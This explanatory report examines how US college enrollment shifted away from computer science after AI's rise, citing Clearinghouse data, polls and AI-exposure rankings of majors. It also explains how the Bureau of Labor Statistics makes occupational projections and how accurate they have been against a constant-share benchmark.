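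An AI exposure ranking has the same risk if most students use it. If it steers them away from the same occupations and employers still need beginners there, the few who ignore it will face less competition and probably earn more. An experiment with 3,000 students can't detect this, because pay would change only if a large share of the cohort followed the ranking.

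## How students and universities have responded to AI since 2022

Since fall 2025, tens of thousands of US students have left computer science or stayed out of it, while enrollment in health care, engineering and data science has grown. Economists disagree about how much of this is a response to AI, partly because they disagree about which majors AI threatens. Universities respond more slowly than students, and several had only recently finished expanding their computer science departments when the decline began.

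### The end of the computing boom

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, collects records from colleges that enroll 97 percent of students at US institutions eligible for federal student aid. It groups computer science with related majors under computer and information sciences, or computing for short.

The Washington Post's *Fewer students choose computer science* reports that the number of four-year computer science degrees granted each year rose about fivefold between 2008 and 2024. In fall 2025, undergraduate computing enrollment at four-year colleges fell 8.1 percent, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Computing lost 54,000 students and dropped from the fourth-largest undergraduate major to the sixth, according to *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*,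 a summary of the Post's reporting.

The table shows how computing enrollment changed from a year earlier. The other fall 2025 figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), except the two-year college figure, which is preliminary and comes from the Clearinghouse's *Higher Ed Enrollment Continues Its Comeback After Pandemic-Era Dip*. The spring figures come from the Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), and the newest ones come from the Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

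| Term | Four-year colleges | Mainly associate-degree colleges that also award bachelor's degrees | Two-year colleges | Graduate programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | −3.6% | −5.8% (preliminary) | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% | – |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | – | −12.3% | −10.4% |

Some reports quote the 3.6 percent figure without explaining that it covers only a small group of colleges. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment is plunging*, set it beside the 8.4 percent fall at four-year colleges in spring 2026, which makes the decline appear to more than double within months. The decline at four-year colleges hardly changed between the two terms. The fall 2025 and spring 2026 figures cover mostly the same students in the same academic year, so adding them would count one decline twice.

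The fall 2026 figures in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) are preliminary. They cover 46 percent of institutions and nearly eight million students, and the final figures will come out in January. The revision may be small, since a year earlier the drop in graduate computing went from 15 percent in the preliminary data to 14.0 percent in the final data. If the 12.4 percent decline holds, four-year colleges now have about 531,000 undergraduates in computing, a fifth fewer than two years ago. Total undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6 percent, so a lack of students doesn't explain the decline in computing.

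New students' choices have changed more than these totals have, because most students enrolled in any year picked their major earlier. Suppose a department has four classes of 100 students. If 100 seniors graduate and 68 freshmen replace them, enrollment falls by 8 percent. If 54 freshmen replace the next 100 seniors, it falls by another 12 percent. Declines of the size in the table could therefore mean that the entering class has nearly halved in two years. The real drop is probably smaller, since some of the missing students are sophomores and juniors who switched to another major.

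Few of the missing students seem to have left college altogether. Among bachelor's students who started in computer science in fall 2024, 85.0 percent were still in college a year later, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. This was the lowest share among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1 percent in engineering, the highest. But it was only 1.3 percentage points lower than for computer science students who started in 2022, too small a change to explain much of the decline.

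Health majors grew the most steadily, rising for the third year in a row in spring 2026, by 6.0 to 7.1 percent depending on the type of college (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Final Spring Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Undergraduate engineering grew 7.3 percent in fall 2025, with mechanical engineering up 11 percent and electrical engineering up 14 percent, but computer engineering shrank (National Student Clearinghouse, *Postsecondary Enrollment Rises as Academic Trends Shift*, 2026).

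### What students tell pollsters

In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 associate and bachelor's degree students. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42 percent of bachelor's students and 56 percent of associate students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* reports that 16 percent of all the students surveyed said they had already done so.

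That last figure is hard to reconcile with the enrollment records. Sixteen percent of all US undergraduates would be about 2.6 million people, nearly fifty times the number of students that computing lost in fall 2025. Many of the moves must have canceled out. Some students probably also named AI as the reason for a change they would have made anyway, and the poll has no comparison group to show how many.

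The poll also doesn't show which way students moved. A student worried about AI might leave a field exposed to it, while another might enter that field to learn how to use AI. A quarter of technology students said AI led them to change their major. If pollsters grouped them by their current field, some of them had moved into technology because of AI. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, Cullen et al. (2026) plan to test both interpretations by telling some participants that AI exposure may improve job opportunities and others that it may worsen them.

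Individual stories can also differ from the overall trend. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *College students are changing course in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors* (2026) describes Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio who dropped business analytics because of AI. At the time, data analytics was one of the fastest-growing majors in the country.

### Which majors count as exposed

The strongest claim that students are avoiding AI comes from an analysis by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, described in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman's economists used Census Bureau survey data from 2022 to 2024 to find which jobs recent graduates of more than 180 majors held. They scored more than 300 occupations for the risk that AI would automate them, and used the weighted average score for each major's graduates as that major's risk.

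Computer science, statistics, and management and quantitative methods had the highest estimated risk, while nursing, pharmacy and education were among the safest. Enrollment in computer science and computer programming each fell by more than 10 percent in 2025–26, while enrollment in health care and engineering grew by about 3 percent on average. Before 2024–25, the economists found no link between a major's risk and its enrollment.

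Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found no general move away from AI-exposed degrees. They sorted 39 groups of degrees into fifths by AI exposure, based on the jobs that graduates aged 22 to 27 held between 2009 and 2019. Enrollment in the most exposed degrees was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other exposed fields more than offset the fall in computing.

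The change in enrollment from 2024 to 2025 is a better test of how students reacted to ChatGPT than the change from 2017 to 2025, because five of those eight years came before its release and included much of the computing boom. Eckhardt and Goldschlag fitted a line relating the one-year change to each major's AI exposure and got a slope of −17.17, with a standard error of 8.97. If exposure runs from 0 to 1, as in the scores they used, enrollment grew about 1.7 percentage points less in a major that scored 0.1 higher. They call the slope statistically insignificant, which is correct at the 5 percent level, but it is 1.9 times its standard error and the threshold is about 2. With only 39 groups of degrees, a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

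The two analyses therefore disagree more about how to label majors than about what students did. The Economic Innovation Group uses scores that rise whenever AI can help with a task, whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. Goldman tried to measure only the risk of replacement. A third analysis, by Light (2026), scores the content of college courses instead of occupations.

| Major | Enrollment, fall 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Economic Innovation Group | Light |
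|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Down | High risk | High exposure | High exposure |
| Engineering | Up | Lower risk | High exposure | Lower exposure |
| Business | Up | Elevated risk where it leads to finance or consulting | High exposure | Lower exposure |

Engineering is large and growing, so students will appear to be moving toward AI if a ranking puts engineering near the top, and away from it if engineering is lower. Data science and computer science are both near the top of Light's ranking, and data science is growing quickly. Probably few students consult any such ranking.

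Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, also tested the link between AI exposure and course enrollment at more than 1,000 US colleges. Before ChatGPT, enrollment in more and less exposed fields moved in parallel. The trends began to diverge in 2023–24, and by 2025–26 enrollment in a field one standard deviation more exposed than another had fallen about 1.5 percent relative to the less exposed field. Light's example of a one-standard-deviation difference is the gap between sociology and computer science. Computing lost more than five times as much in a single year, so its decline must have causes well beyond general exposure to AI.

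Evidence from the United Kingdom also suggests that students are not generally avoiding subjects exposed to AI. Applications to heavily exposed subjects rose even as entry-level openings in those fields began to fall, according to King's College London's *Students not yet dissuaded by AI exposure in choice of degree subject*. UK students apply for a particular subject, so applications are a good measure of what they want to study, even where places are limited. AI may influence some groups more than others. Seith (2026), in *How AI is influencing students’ university decisions*, cites research in which AI had influenced the university decisions of nearly a quarter of students at international schools.

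Students still choose degrees exposed to AI partly because those degrees pay well. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that graduates with the most exposed degrees earned the highest wages. Students who trust current pay more than predictions about AI will keep choosing these degrees until that pay falls.

### Layoffs, interest rates and new labels

Computing enrollment could have fallen without AI. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent in 2023, and technology companies that had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap cut staff. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, cited both AI and "fairly significant layoffs" at large companies as reasons for the major's roughly 10 percent drop in enrollment last year. Computer science enrollment also rose and fell around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s, long before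 software could write useful programs.

The timing of the drop in computer science enrollment is consistent with students reacting to the job market. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that bachelor's programs in computer science, excluding related majors, had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. Enrollment was still at near-record levels almost two years after ChatGPT came out, and it began to drop only after new graduates had started to struggle. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei notes that such changes have usually taken a few years, because students need to see what happens to the classes ahead of them.

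Students who base their expectations on the past would behave this way. But AI tools also became much better at programming between 2023 and 2025, so students who look ahead had better reasons to leave computer science in 2025 than in 2023. AI and the weak job market are not separate causes either, since some employers may be hiring fewer beginners because AI does their work. Researchers dispute how much of the hiring slowdown is due to AI. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Morgan Frank and colleagues argue that conditions in exposed occupations were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release.

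A recovery in hiring should help separate the two explanations. If students left because jobs were scarce, they should return a year or two after jobs do, as in a cobweb model. If they left because they expect AI to do most programming, better hiring alone won't bring them back.

New categories of majors explain part of the decline, but not most of it. Since 2020, the federal classification has had separate entries for data science and data analytics. Both count as interdisciplinary rather than computing, so students who would once have majored in computer science may now be missing from the computing total. The two majors grew from a few hundred students in 2020 to more than 35,000 in fall 2025, apparently counting only undergraduates. That is an average gain of about 7,000 a year, while computing lost 54,000 in one year. Even if the two majors had doubled in 2025, and every added student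 would otherwise have chosen computing, they would account for only about a third of the loss.

New AI majors are an even weaker explanation. The federal classification lists artificial intelligence within computing, so colleges that use that code still report these students under computing. The Clearinghouse also found declines in nearly every major group within computing.

Graduate programs have additional problems. Their computing enrollment fell by about 31,000 in fall 2025, to 190,000. The Clearinghouse counted 10,000 fewer international graduate students across all fields that term, but it probably missed many, since its count implies a total of only about 170,000 before the drop. International students could therefore account for more of the computing decline than the count suggests. New limits on federal loans to graduate students took effect in the 2026–27 academic year. Total enrollment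 in master's programs fell 3.7 percent in fall 2026, but Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, told Palmer and Knott that the data can't show whether the loan limits were responsible.

Students' choices look more like a reaction to news about programming jobs than a general move away from work exposed to AI. Computer engineering shrank while the rest of engineering grew, business and data science gained students, and applications to exposed subjects rose in the United Kingdom. AI very likely contributed to the news about programming, but nobody has yet measured how much.

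### The second lag

Universities add a second delay on top of the training lag, because they need to see enrollment rise, find money, hire staff and put up buildings before they can teach more students. If demand falls in the meantime, the new capacity arrives when fewer students want it.

Dartmouth College planned a $200 million expansion in 2018, partly to house its computer science department. The number of computer science majors there peaked at 263 in 2021, a year before the building opened, and had fallen to 212 by 2026. At the University of Michigan, the number of majors rose from 748 in fall 2013 to 2,503 in fall 2023. Nearly 1,200 students took one required course in a single term, and assistants had to limit each student to five minutes of help. Michigan's computer science enrollment has since fallen by 48 percent. Some of the decline may be deliberate, because the department took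 steps to relieve the crowding.

The same pattern appears at very different colleges. The University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 undergraduates in computer science in 2015 and 672 in 2024, after nine straight years of growth. In 2025 the number fell 17 percent to 555, according to MarketWatch. Carleton College in Minnesota, where students declare a major by the end of their second year, has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class. That gap is consistent with a halving of the entering computer science class, although numbers at one small college can vary a lot from year to year.

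During the boom, departments that couldn't grow fast enough turned students away. Williams College in Massachusetts had to drop large numbers of students from its introductory courses, and some universities made students apply separately for the major. These limits kept some people out of a field that later had too few jobs for beginners, as limited nursing places do in the cobweb model. They also delay the drop in enrollment when interest falls. A department with 700 interested students and 500 places can lose 200 of those students and still fill every place. Where places were scarce, computing enrollment may therefore have fallen by less than the number of students who wanted to study computing.

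Enrollment in Williams's computer science courses more than tripled, from 286 in 2011 to 881 in 2024, then fell to 645 in 2026. The department chair, Mark Hopkins, called the drop a relief because the college no longer has to turn away so many students. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* reports a similar reaction from a Princeton professor, who said of having fewer majors that "everybody is kind of happy about that". A decline is easier to welcome at well-funded colleges with full classrooms than at Neumont University, a for-profit school in Utah that renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and dropped that name in 2025.

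Universities find it harder to shrink departments than to expand them. Conzelmann and colleagues found that colleges meet rising demand partly by hiring outside the tenure track, and colleges can let those contracts end. Departments that hired permanent professors have fewer options. Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College, told MarketWatch that with tenured faculty "you're kind of stuck". Faculty at several institutions said their departments had rushed to hire when interest peaked around 2023 and now have more instructors than they need.

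Northwestern University's computer science department doubled in size during the boom and sometimes had no room for non-majors. As the number of new computer science majors has shrunk, its professors have begun teaching students from other majors instead. According to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), the department is so busy that its chair is trying to hire three more professors.

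Neumont's chief executive, Aaron Reed, predicts that falling enrollment could eventually create a shortage of computer science graduates. Reed's school sells these degrees, but his reasoning follows the cobweb model. The students who entered in 2025 and 2026 will graduate around 2029 and 2030, in much smaller classes than those of 2024 to 2026. They will compete with fewer classmates, but also with older graduates still looking for a first programming job. The smaller classes will help them only if employers still want beginners.

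### New programs in AI

In early 2026, US universities offered 73 undergraduate majors in AI, 89 minors and 118 concentrations within other degrees, according to *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026). Concentrations are the most common, probably because a department can add one to an existing degree, usually with less outside approval than a new major. They let colleges respond more quickly but change less of what students learn.

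A task force led by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, revises the model curriculum for computer science about once every ten years. The latest version, from 2023, recommends that 12 of 270 core hours (4.4 percent) cover AI, though departments can teach more. If the usual interval holds, the next version will come out around 2033.

Some universities now want every student to learn about AI. Purdue University has made it a graduation requirement. Ohio State University wants all students to be "fluent" in AI as it applies to their own major, starting with the class of 2029. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the University of Florida teaches more than 200 AI-related courses to 14,000 students a year, and that 71 percent of its spring 2026 graduates had taken at least one. Colby, a small college in Maine, ran an eight-week summer program for 30 students from 23 majors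 and required no programming experience.

A general AI requirement is safer than a new AI major because it assumes only that most graduates will use AI at work, and doesn't depend on a forecast of which occupations will grow. A major in AI commits students for four years to a field whose methods change within months. Courses that teach today's tools may be out of date by graduation, so general requirements will probably be most useful where they teach students to check AI output. David Watts, who runs Colby's AI institute, argues that engineers will still need enough knowledge to notice when AI gets something wrong.

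In 2024–25, 56 percent of students on AI courses in the United Kingdom came from abroad, and two-thirds of all students on these courses were taking taught postgraduate degrees, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flexibility needed’ to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars*. Taught master's degrees there usually take one year, so the training lag is much shorter than for a bachelor's degree. But universities earn high fees from international students, and a course can fill for years without any evidence that employers value it, so enrollment shows only that students want the course.

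### What existing courses teach

Most students will take courses that existed before ChatGPT, so changes to those courses matter more than new majors. Light measured how much they overlap with what AI can do, using course descriptions from 1,019 colleges. Software broke each description down into pairs of a verb and an object, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", which stand for the tasks students learn. The exposure of a field is

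exposure = sum over all pairs d of x(d) · w(d)

where x(d) is the share of the field's pairs that are pair d, and w(d) is how exposed that task is to AI, from 0 to 1. The values of w come from ratings of whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could cut the time a work task takes by at least half. In economics courses, "analyze data" made up 1.8 percent of all pairs. If its w were 0.8, it would add 0.018 × 0.8 = 0.0144 to the exposure of economics.

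The fields most exposed to AI were statistics and data science, followed by computer science, English and the social sciences. The typical field was about half a standard deviation more exposed to AI than the average occupation, but almost every field was less exposed to robots. Light checked the method by comparing each field's tasks with those of the jobs its graduates take. The rank correlation was 0.31, so the two are related, but only loosely. The scores are based on a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so they probably understate how much of this coursework AI can now do.

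A course with a high score may still keep its value. Schools still teach arithmetic although calculators do it better, because students need it for harder work. Light's immediate concern is that when students have AI do their assignments, neither they nor their teachers know what they have learned. If so, a degree could lose value even where employers still want the skill, because the graduate may not have it and the grade no longer shows whether they do.

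Instructors have added AI policies to their syllabi but changed their grading much less. Light collected about 1.1 million syllabi from 20 or so universities, most of them in Texas, where the law requires public universities to post syllabi. Before ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of the syllabi mentioned AI tools, and by fall 2025 more than half had a policy on them. The share of the grade that came from essays had fallen by about a tenth by then, while the shares from presentations and participation had risen slightly. Take-home and other unsupervised exams fell below their pre-pandemic level, but some of that decline was probably a return to normal after the pandemic.

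When the pandemic closed classrooms in 2020, the same universities changed their grading within a term. Light suggests that they had no choice because in-person exams were impossible, whereas teachers can keep setting essays after ChatGPT even though they learn less from the grades. Instructors may also be waiting to see whether employers will expect graduates to use AI or to work without it. Syllabi are not enough to determine how much teaching has changed, since an instructor can replace half the topics and leave the grading as it was.

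Measured against AI patents instead of GPT-4's abilities, course content became steadily more exposed to AI from the early 2010s, mainly because tasks such as "analyze data" and "build model" spread from statistics into subjects such as public health and education. Employer demand for data skills was high at the time, and colleges took years to build them into ordinary courses. Many students now taking those courses will graduate into a market where AI does much of the routine analysis.

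## How official occupational projections are made and how accurate they have been

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes new occupational projections every year. For a single occupation, the projections have been only slightly more accurate than assuming that the occupation will keep its current share of all jobs. They are more useful for sorting occupations into likely fast and slow growers. Their most common fault is showing too little change.

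### Six steps from population to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts by projecting how many people will want to work. It splits the Census Bureau's population projections by age, sex, race and ethnicity, then multiplies each group by its projected participation rate, the share of the group that will be working or looking for work. Analysts project each rate by extending its past trend. Extending the rate r in a straight line could eventually take it above 100 percent, so they extend ln(r / (1 − r)) instead and convert the result back, which keeps the projected rate between 0 and 100 percent, according to the BLS methods handbook.

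BLS then enters the projected labor force into a model of the whole economy, which it licenses from S&P Global Market Intelligence. The model projects gross domestic product (GDP) and its main parts, such as consumer spending and exports, assuming the economy reaches full employment in the final year. BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes the labor force as the most important outside input at this stage. Next, BLS divides GDP among products. It splits consumer spending into 78 categories and projects each one largely from its past relationship with income and prices.

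The fourth step is to work out how much each industry has to produce. People who buy cars also create demand for steel, electricity and accounting, and BLS has tables that record how much of each product every industry uses. In simplified form, let f be the value of what final customers buy from each industry, and let A be a table of how many dollars of each industry's output go into one dollar of every other industry's. Total output x then satisfies

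x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. With a single industry that uses up 20 cents of its own output for every dollar it produces, customers can buy $100 worth only if the industry produces 100 / (1 − 0.2) = $125.

In the fifth step, BLS estimates how many hours of work each industry will need, based on its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend. It then converts hours into jobs. The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations, using a large table called the National Employment Matrix:

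jobs in occupation o = sum over all industries i of s(o, i) × E(i)

E(i) is the number of jobs in industry i, and s(o, i) is the share of those jobs in occupation o. BLS can repeat the six steps until the results are consistent.

Analysts can greatly change an occupation's outlook in this last step. Suppose an industry has a million jobs, 5 percent of them for accountants, and BLS expects the industry to grow by 10 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent, the number of accountants also rises by 10 percent, from 50,000 to 55,000. If analysts decide that software will cut the share to 4.5 percent, the number instead falls by 1 percent, to 49,500.

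The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its projection of total employment largely on the size of the labor force, so its projections can't show AI causing mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity by the same amount in every industry, BLS would project more output and the same number of jobs. Unequal gains would move jobs between industries, but BLS says it has no data on how the gains will differ. It therefore keeps projected productivity growth in line with history instead of making adjustments it considers highly speculative.

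### How analysts adjust for technology

Before analysts change an occupation's projected share of an industry's jobs, they read research, interview experts and study past trends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table of the factors behind these changes. Analysts generally wait for convincing evidence that a change will last.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, describe two earlier BLS decisions about new technology. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were about to replace film, but the number of photographic process workers had not yet fallen. BLS projected that it would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. It fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving trucks to replace drivers. BLS made no adjustment because it thought regulation and safety concerns would slow the adoption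 of these trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

BLS staff picked these examples themselves, so they don't show how often such decisions turn out well. The camera decision was also easier than most, because digital cameras did the same job as film cameras and people were already buying them. Even so, the projected fall was only about a third of the actual one.

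Machovec and colleagues considered AI's effects on occupations one at a time, using what BLS knew in June 2024. The table shows some of their results for 2023–33. BLS expected total employment to grow by 4.0 percent over that decade.

| Occupation | Projected change | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Cheaper software may sell more, and companies need people to build AI systems |
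| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% | Older clients, who have more complex finances, rarely trust automated advice |
| Civil engineers | +6.5% | Regulations require engineers to review and approve the work |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Lawyers still have to check AI's output and advise clients |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
| Credit analysts | −3.9% | AI can combine financial data into a rating, which is the core of the job |
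| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | AI can estimate damage from photographs |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | AI can easily replicate the main tasks |

AI can affect both an industry's projected growth and the projected demand for particular occupations within it. BLS projected only 1.6 percent growth for the legal services industry, which employs more than half of all lawyers, partly because it expected law firms to adopt AI tools. Analysts then judged that AI would reduce demand for paralegals more than for lawyers.

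AI's effect on the number of software developer jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each program by a small amount, x percent, and the price also falls by x percent. If the elasticity is ε, purchases rise by about εx percent, so the number of jobs changes by about (ε − 1)x percent. When x is 10, employment rises by about 5 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by about 5 percent if it is 0.5.

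Machovec and colleagues write that there is "no clear evidence" that productivity gains will outweigh the demand for developers. But they don't estimate the elasticity, and their own case for growth rests on reasoning rather than measurement. BLS therefore assumes growth by default and requires evidence only for a decline. This is sensible for technologies that spread slowly, because many past warnings of job losses proved wrong, but it is riskier for an occupation whose main task AI is quickly getting better at.

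Within two editions, BLS lowered its projection for developers from the 17.9 percent in the table to about 10 percent.

BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that analysts used AI exposure scores to choose which of about 800 occupations to study closely. In the newest edition, most of the changes BLS made for AI were in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. BLS now also publishes its own exposure categories, but it warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that they are not employment forecasts.

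### The 2014–24 projections

BLS checks its ten-year projections after the period ends. In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, the average projected growth rate was 6.5 percent and the actual rate was 12.9 percent. BLS attributes the difference to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic. A student comparing occupations can mostly ignore this error, because if employment grows faster as a result of a faster-growing labor force, there are more jobs but also more people competing for them.

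BLS also reports that it got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so guessing growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time. BLS projected two declines, and there were four. Those counts are consistent with 20 or 18 correct projections, but 86 percent implies 19, so BLS may have calculated the figure for a different set of occupations. If the true number is 18, BLS did no better than always guessing growth.

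A harder test is to compare BLS with the constant-share benchmark, the simple forecast that each occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. BLS uses this benchmark because every other set of occupational projections derives in some way from its own. The measure of error is

error = sum over all occupations o of |p(o) − a(o)|

where p(o) is the occupation's projected share of all jobs, in percent, and a(o) is its actual share. For the benchmark, p(o) is the share at the start of the decade. Because the measure uses shares, it leaves out the error in total growth.

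For the 22 major groups, the error was 9.6 percentage points for BLS and 11.5 for the benchmark. For detailed occupations, it was 19.6 and 21.1. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the one with too few, so half the error is the percentage of jobs in the wrong occupation. Of every 1,000 jobs in 2024, the BLS projections put about 98 in the wrong detailed occupation and the benchmark about 106, so the six steps placed 7 or 8 more jobs per thousand correctly than the benchmark did.

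The benchmark's error for each group is how far that group's share moved, so comparing it with BLS's error shows how much of the change BLS predicted. Each cell in the table gives BLS's error first and the benchmark's second, in percentage points. The 2008–18 figures come from BLS, and the 2012–22 figures come from its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*.

| Occupational group | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
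|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.22 / 1.11 | 1.57 / 1.39 | 2.17 / 2.11 |
| Business and financial | 0.36 / 0.39 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 1.13 / 1.22 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.28 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.62 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| Legal | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.55 |
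| Office and administrative support | 2.76 / 3.06 | 1.13 / 1.58 | 1.44 / 2.07 |

BLS's best result for 2014–24 was for healthcare practitioners, the group that includes nurses. Their share of jobs rose by 0.55 percentage points, and BLS was off by only 0.04 points. An aging population makes demand for health care unusually easy to foresee. Computing's share rose by 0.62 points, but BLS had expected a rise of about 0.17. Office work's share fell by 2.07 points, more than three times the fall BLS had expected. Legal work's share hardly changed, so almost any cautious forecast would have been close.

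BLS's clearest failure is in projecting management jobs, where it did worse than the benchmark in all three decades. For 2014–24, it expected managers' share of jobs to fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the share rose by about two points. BLS warns that changes in how it classifies occupations make such comparisons harder, but the same error in three evaluations probably has other causes too. The error matters to students because many degrees, such as political science, often lead to management.

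The economists John Bishop and Shani Carter made a similar criticism in 1991, arguing that BLS had missed much of the growth in skilled jobs. The management figures suggest that BLS still underestimates growth in at least one large group of these jobs.

### What a 7 percent gain is worth to a student

For detailed occupations, BLS's error was about 7 percent smaller than the benchmark's in 2014–24. Its advantage has been similar in other decades.

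| Decade | Projected and actual growth | BLS's error | Benchmark's error | Reduction | Occupations where BLS was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 10.1% and 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% | 413 of 737 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% and 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% | 432 of 748 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% and 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% | 475 of 820 |

The last column is the easiest to apply to a personal choice. About 57 percent of the time, the BLS projection for a randomly chosen occupation has been closer to the actual outcome than the benchmark, which assumes that the occupation will keep pace with the economy.

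Students in four-year programs have gained even less from BLS's projections. For occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, BLS's error was 3 percent larger than the benchmark's in 2008–18, 2 percent smaller in 2012–22 and 6 percent smaller in 2014–24. For occupations that require a doctoral or professional degree, such as law, the benchmark was slightly better in 2014–24, although students in these fields train the longest and so most need a good forecast. For jobs that need moderate-term on-the-job training, BLS's error was 16 percent smaller than the benchmark's.

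The measure also gives large occupations much more weight than small ones. Photographic process workers held about 0.06 percent of US jobs in 2004, so even if the occupation had disappeared, that would have added only about 0.06 points to the occupation's error. But the projection was badly wrong for someone who had just trained as one. BLS might score higher or lower on a measure that counted every occupation equally.

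The evaluation also doesn't cover pay. McIntyre and Simkovic found that BLS projections of lawyer openings didn't predict the earnings premium for law graduates, and even a perfect employment forecast could have failed to predict it.

### Earlier evaluations

In its projections for 1988–2000, BLS sorted occupations into growth categories ranging from much faster than average to declining. BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* compared each occupation's projected category with its actual one. The projection was off by two categories for 74 occupations, three for 49, four for 16, and five for 12. In those last 12 cases, BLS had projected very fast growth and the occupation shrank, or the reverse.

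In later evaluations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also checked whether it had correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole, which is close to what a student wants to know. It was right 58 percent of the time for 2004–14, 57 percent for 2006–16 and 52 percent for 2008–18. Random guessing would be right about half the time. BLS made the 2008–18 projections during a recession, while employment was still falling, and the recovery took unusually long.

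The figure for 2012–22 was 67 percent. This may be a real improvement, but BLS describes it as covering occupational groups and the earlier figures as covering occupations, so the two may not be comparable. The decades also overlap, so the evaluations are not fully independent tests. An unusual event between 2012 and 2014, for example, would affect four of the five evaluations since 2004.

### Right order, wrong size

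The economist Maxim Massenkoff found that the growth projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is a good guide to later growth. According to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (The Indicator from Planet Money, 2026), occupations in the top third of projected growth grew by 57 percent on average over two decades, compared with 12 percent for the bottom third. Nearly 70 percent of the time, BLS correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or shrink.

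Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, agrees that BLS often gets the direction right but finds that it consistently underestimates the size of the change. One example is data scientists. Another is secretarial and administrative work, which BLS projected would level off after a long decline.

Both findings can be true, because a forecaster can rank occupations correctly and still expect too little change in all of them. Suppose four occupations' shares of all jobs change by +0.40, +0.10, −0.10 and −0.40 percentage points. The benchmark's error is the sum of the sizes of these changes, 1.00. A forecaster who expects one-tenth of each change ranks the occupations perfectly, but the errors are 0.36, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.36, which add up to 0.90, only 10 percent less than the benchmark's. In general, if a forecaster expects a fraction k of every change,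 the error is (1 − k) times the benchmark's.

A 7 percent gain is therefore compatible with a fairly good ranking, but it doesn't prove that BLS has one. A forecaster who expected larger changes but got several of them wrong could have the same total. The 52 to 67 percent success rates suggest that BLS made both kinds of error.

The 45-point gap that Massenkoff found is also an average over many occupations, and an average can be reliable even if many of the individual projections behind it are poor, as with the success rates above. The two-decade period probably helps too, since trends have more time to show up and a recession in the final year matters less. A university planning programs across many fields can benefit from these averages, but a student who chooses one field takes the full risk that its projection is wrong.

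Even if BLS usually expects too little change, scaling up its projections would not make all of them more accurate. Doubling the projected fall in office work's share for 2014–24 would have cut the error from 1.44 points to about 0.81. But doubling the projected change for management would have increased the error. For healthcare support, whose share barely changed, it would have roughly doubled BLS's error of 0.46 points.

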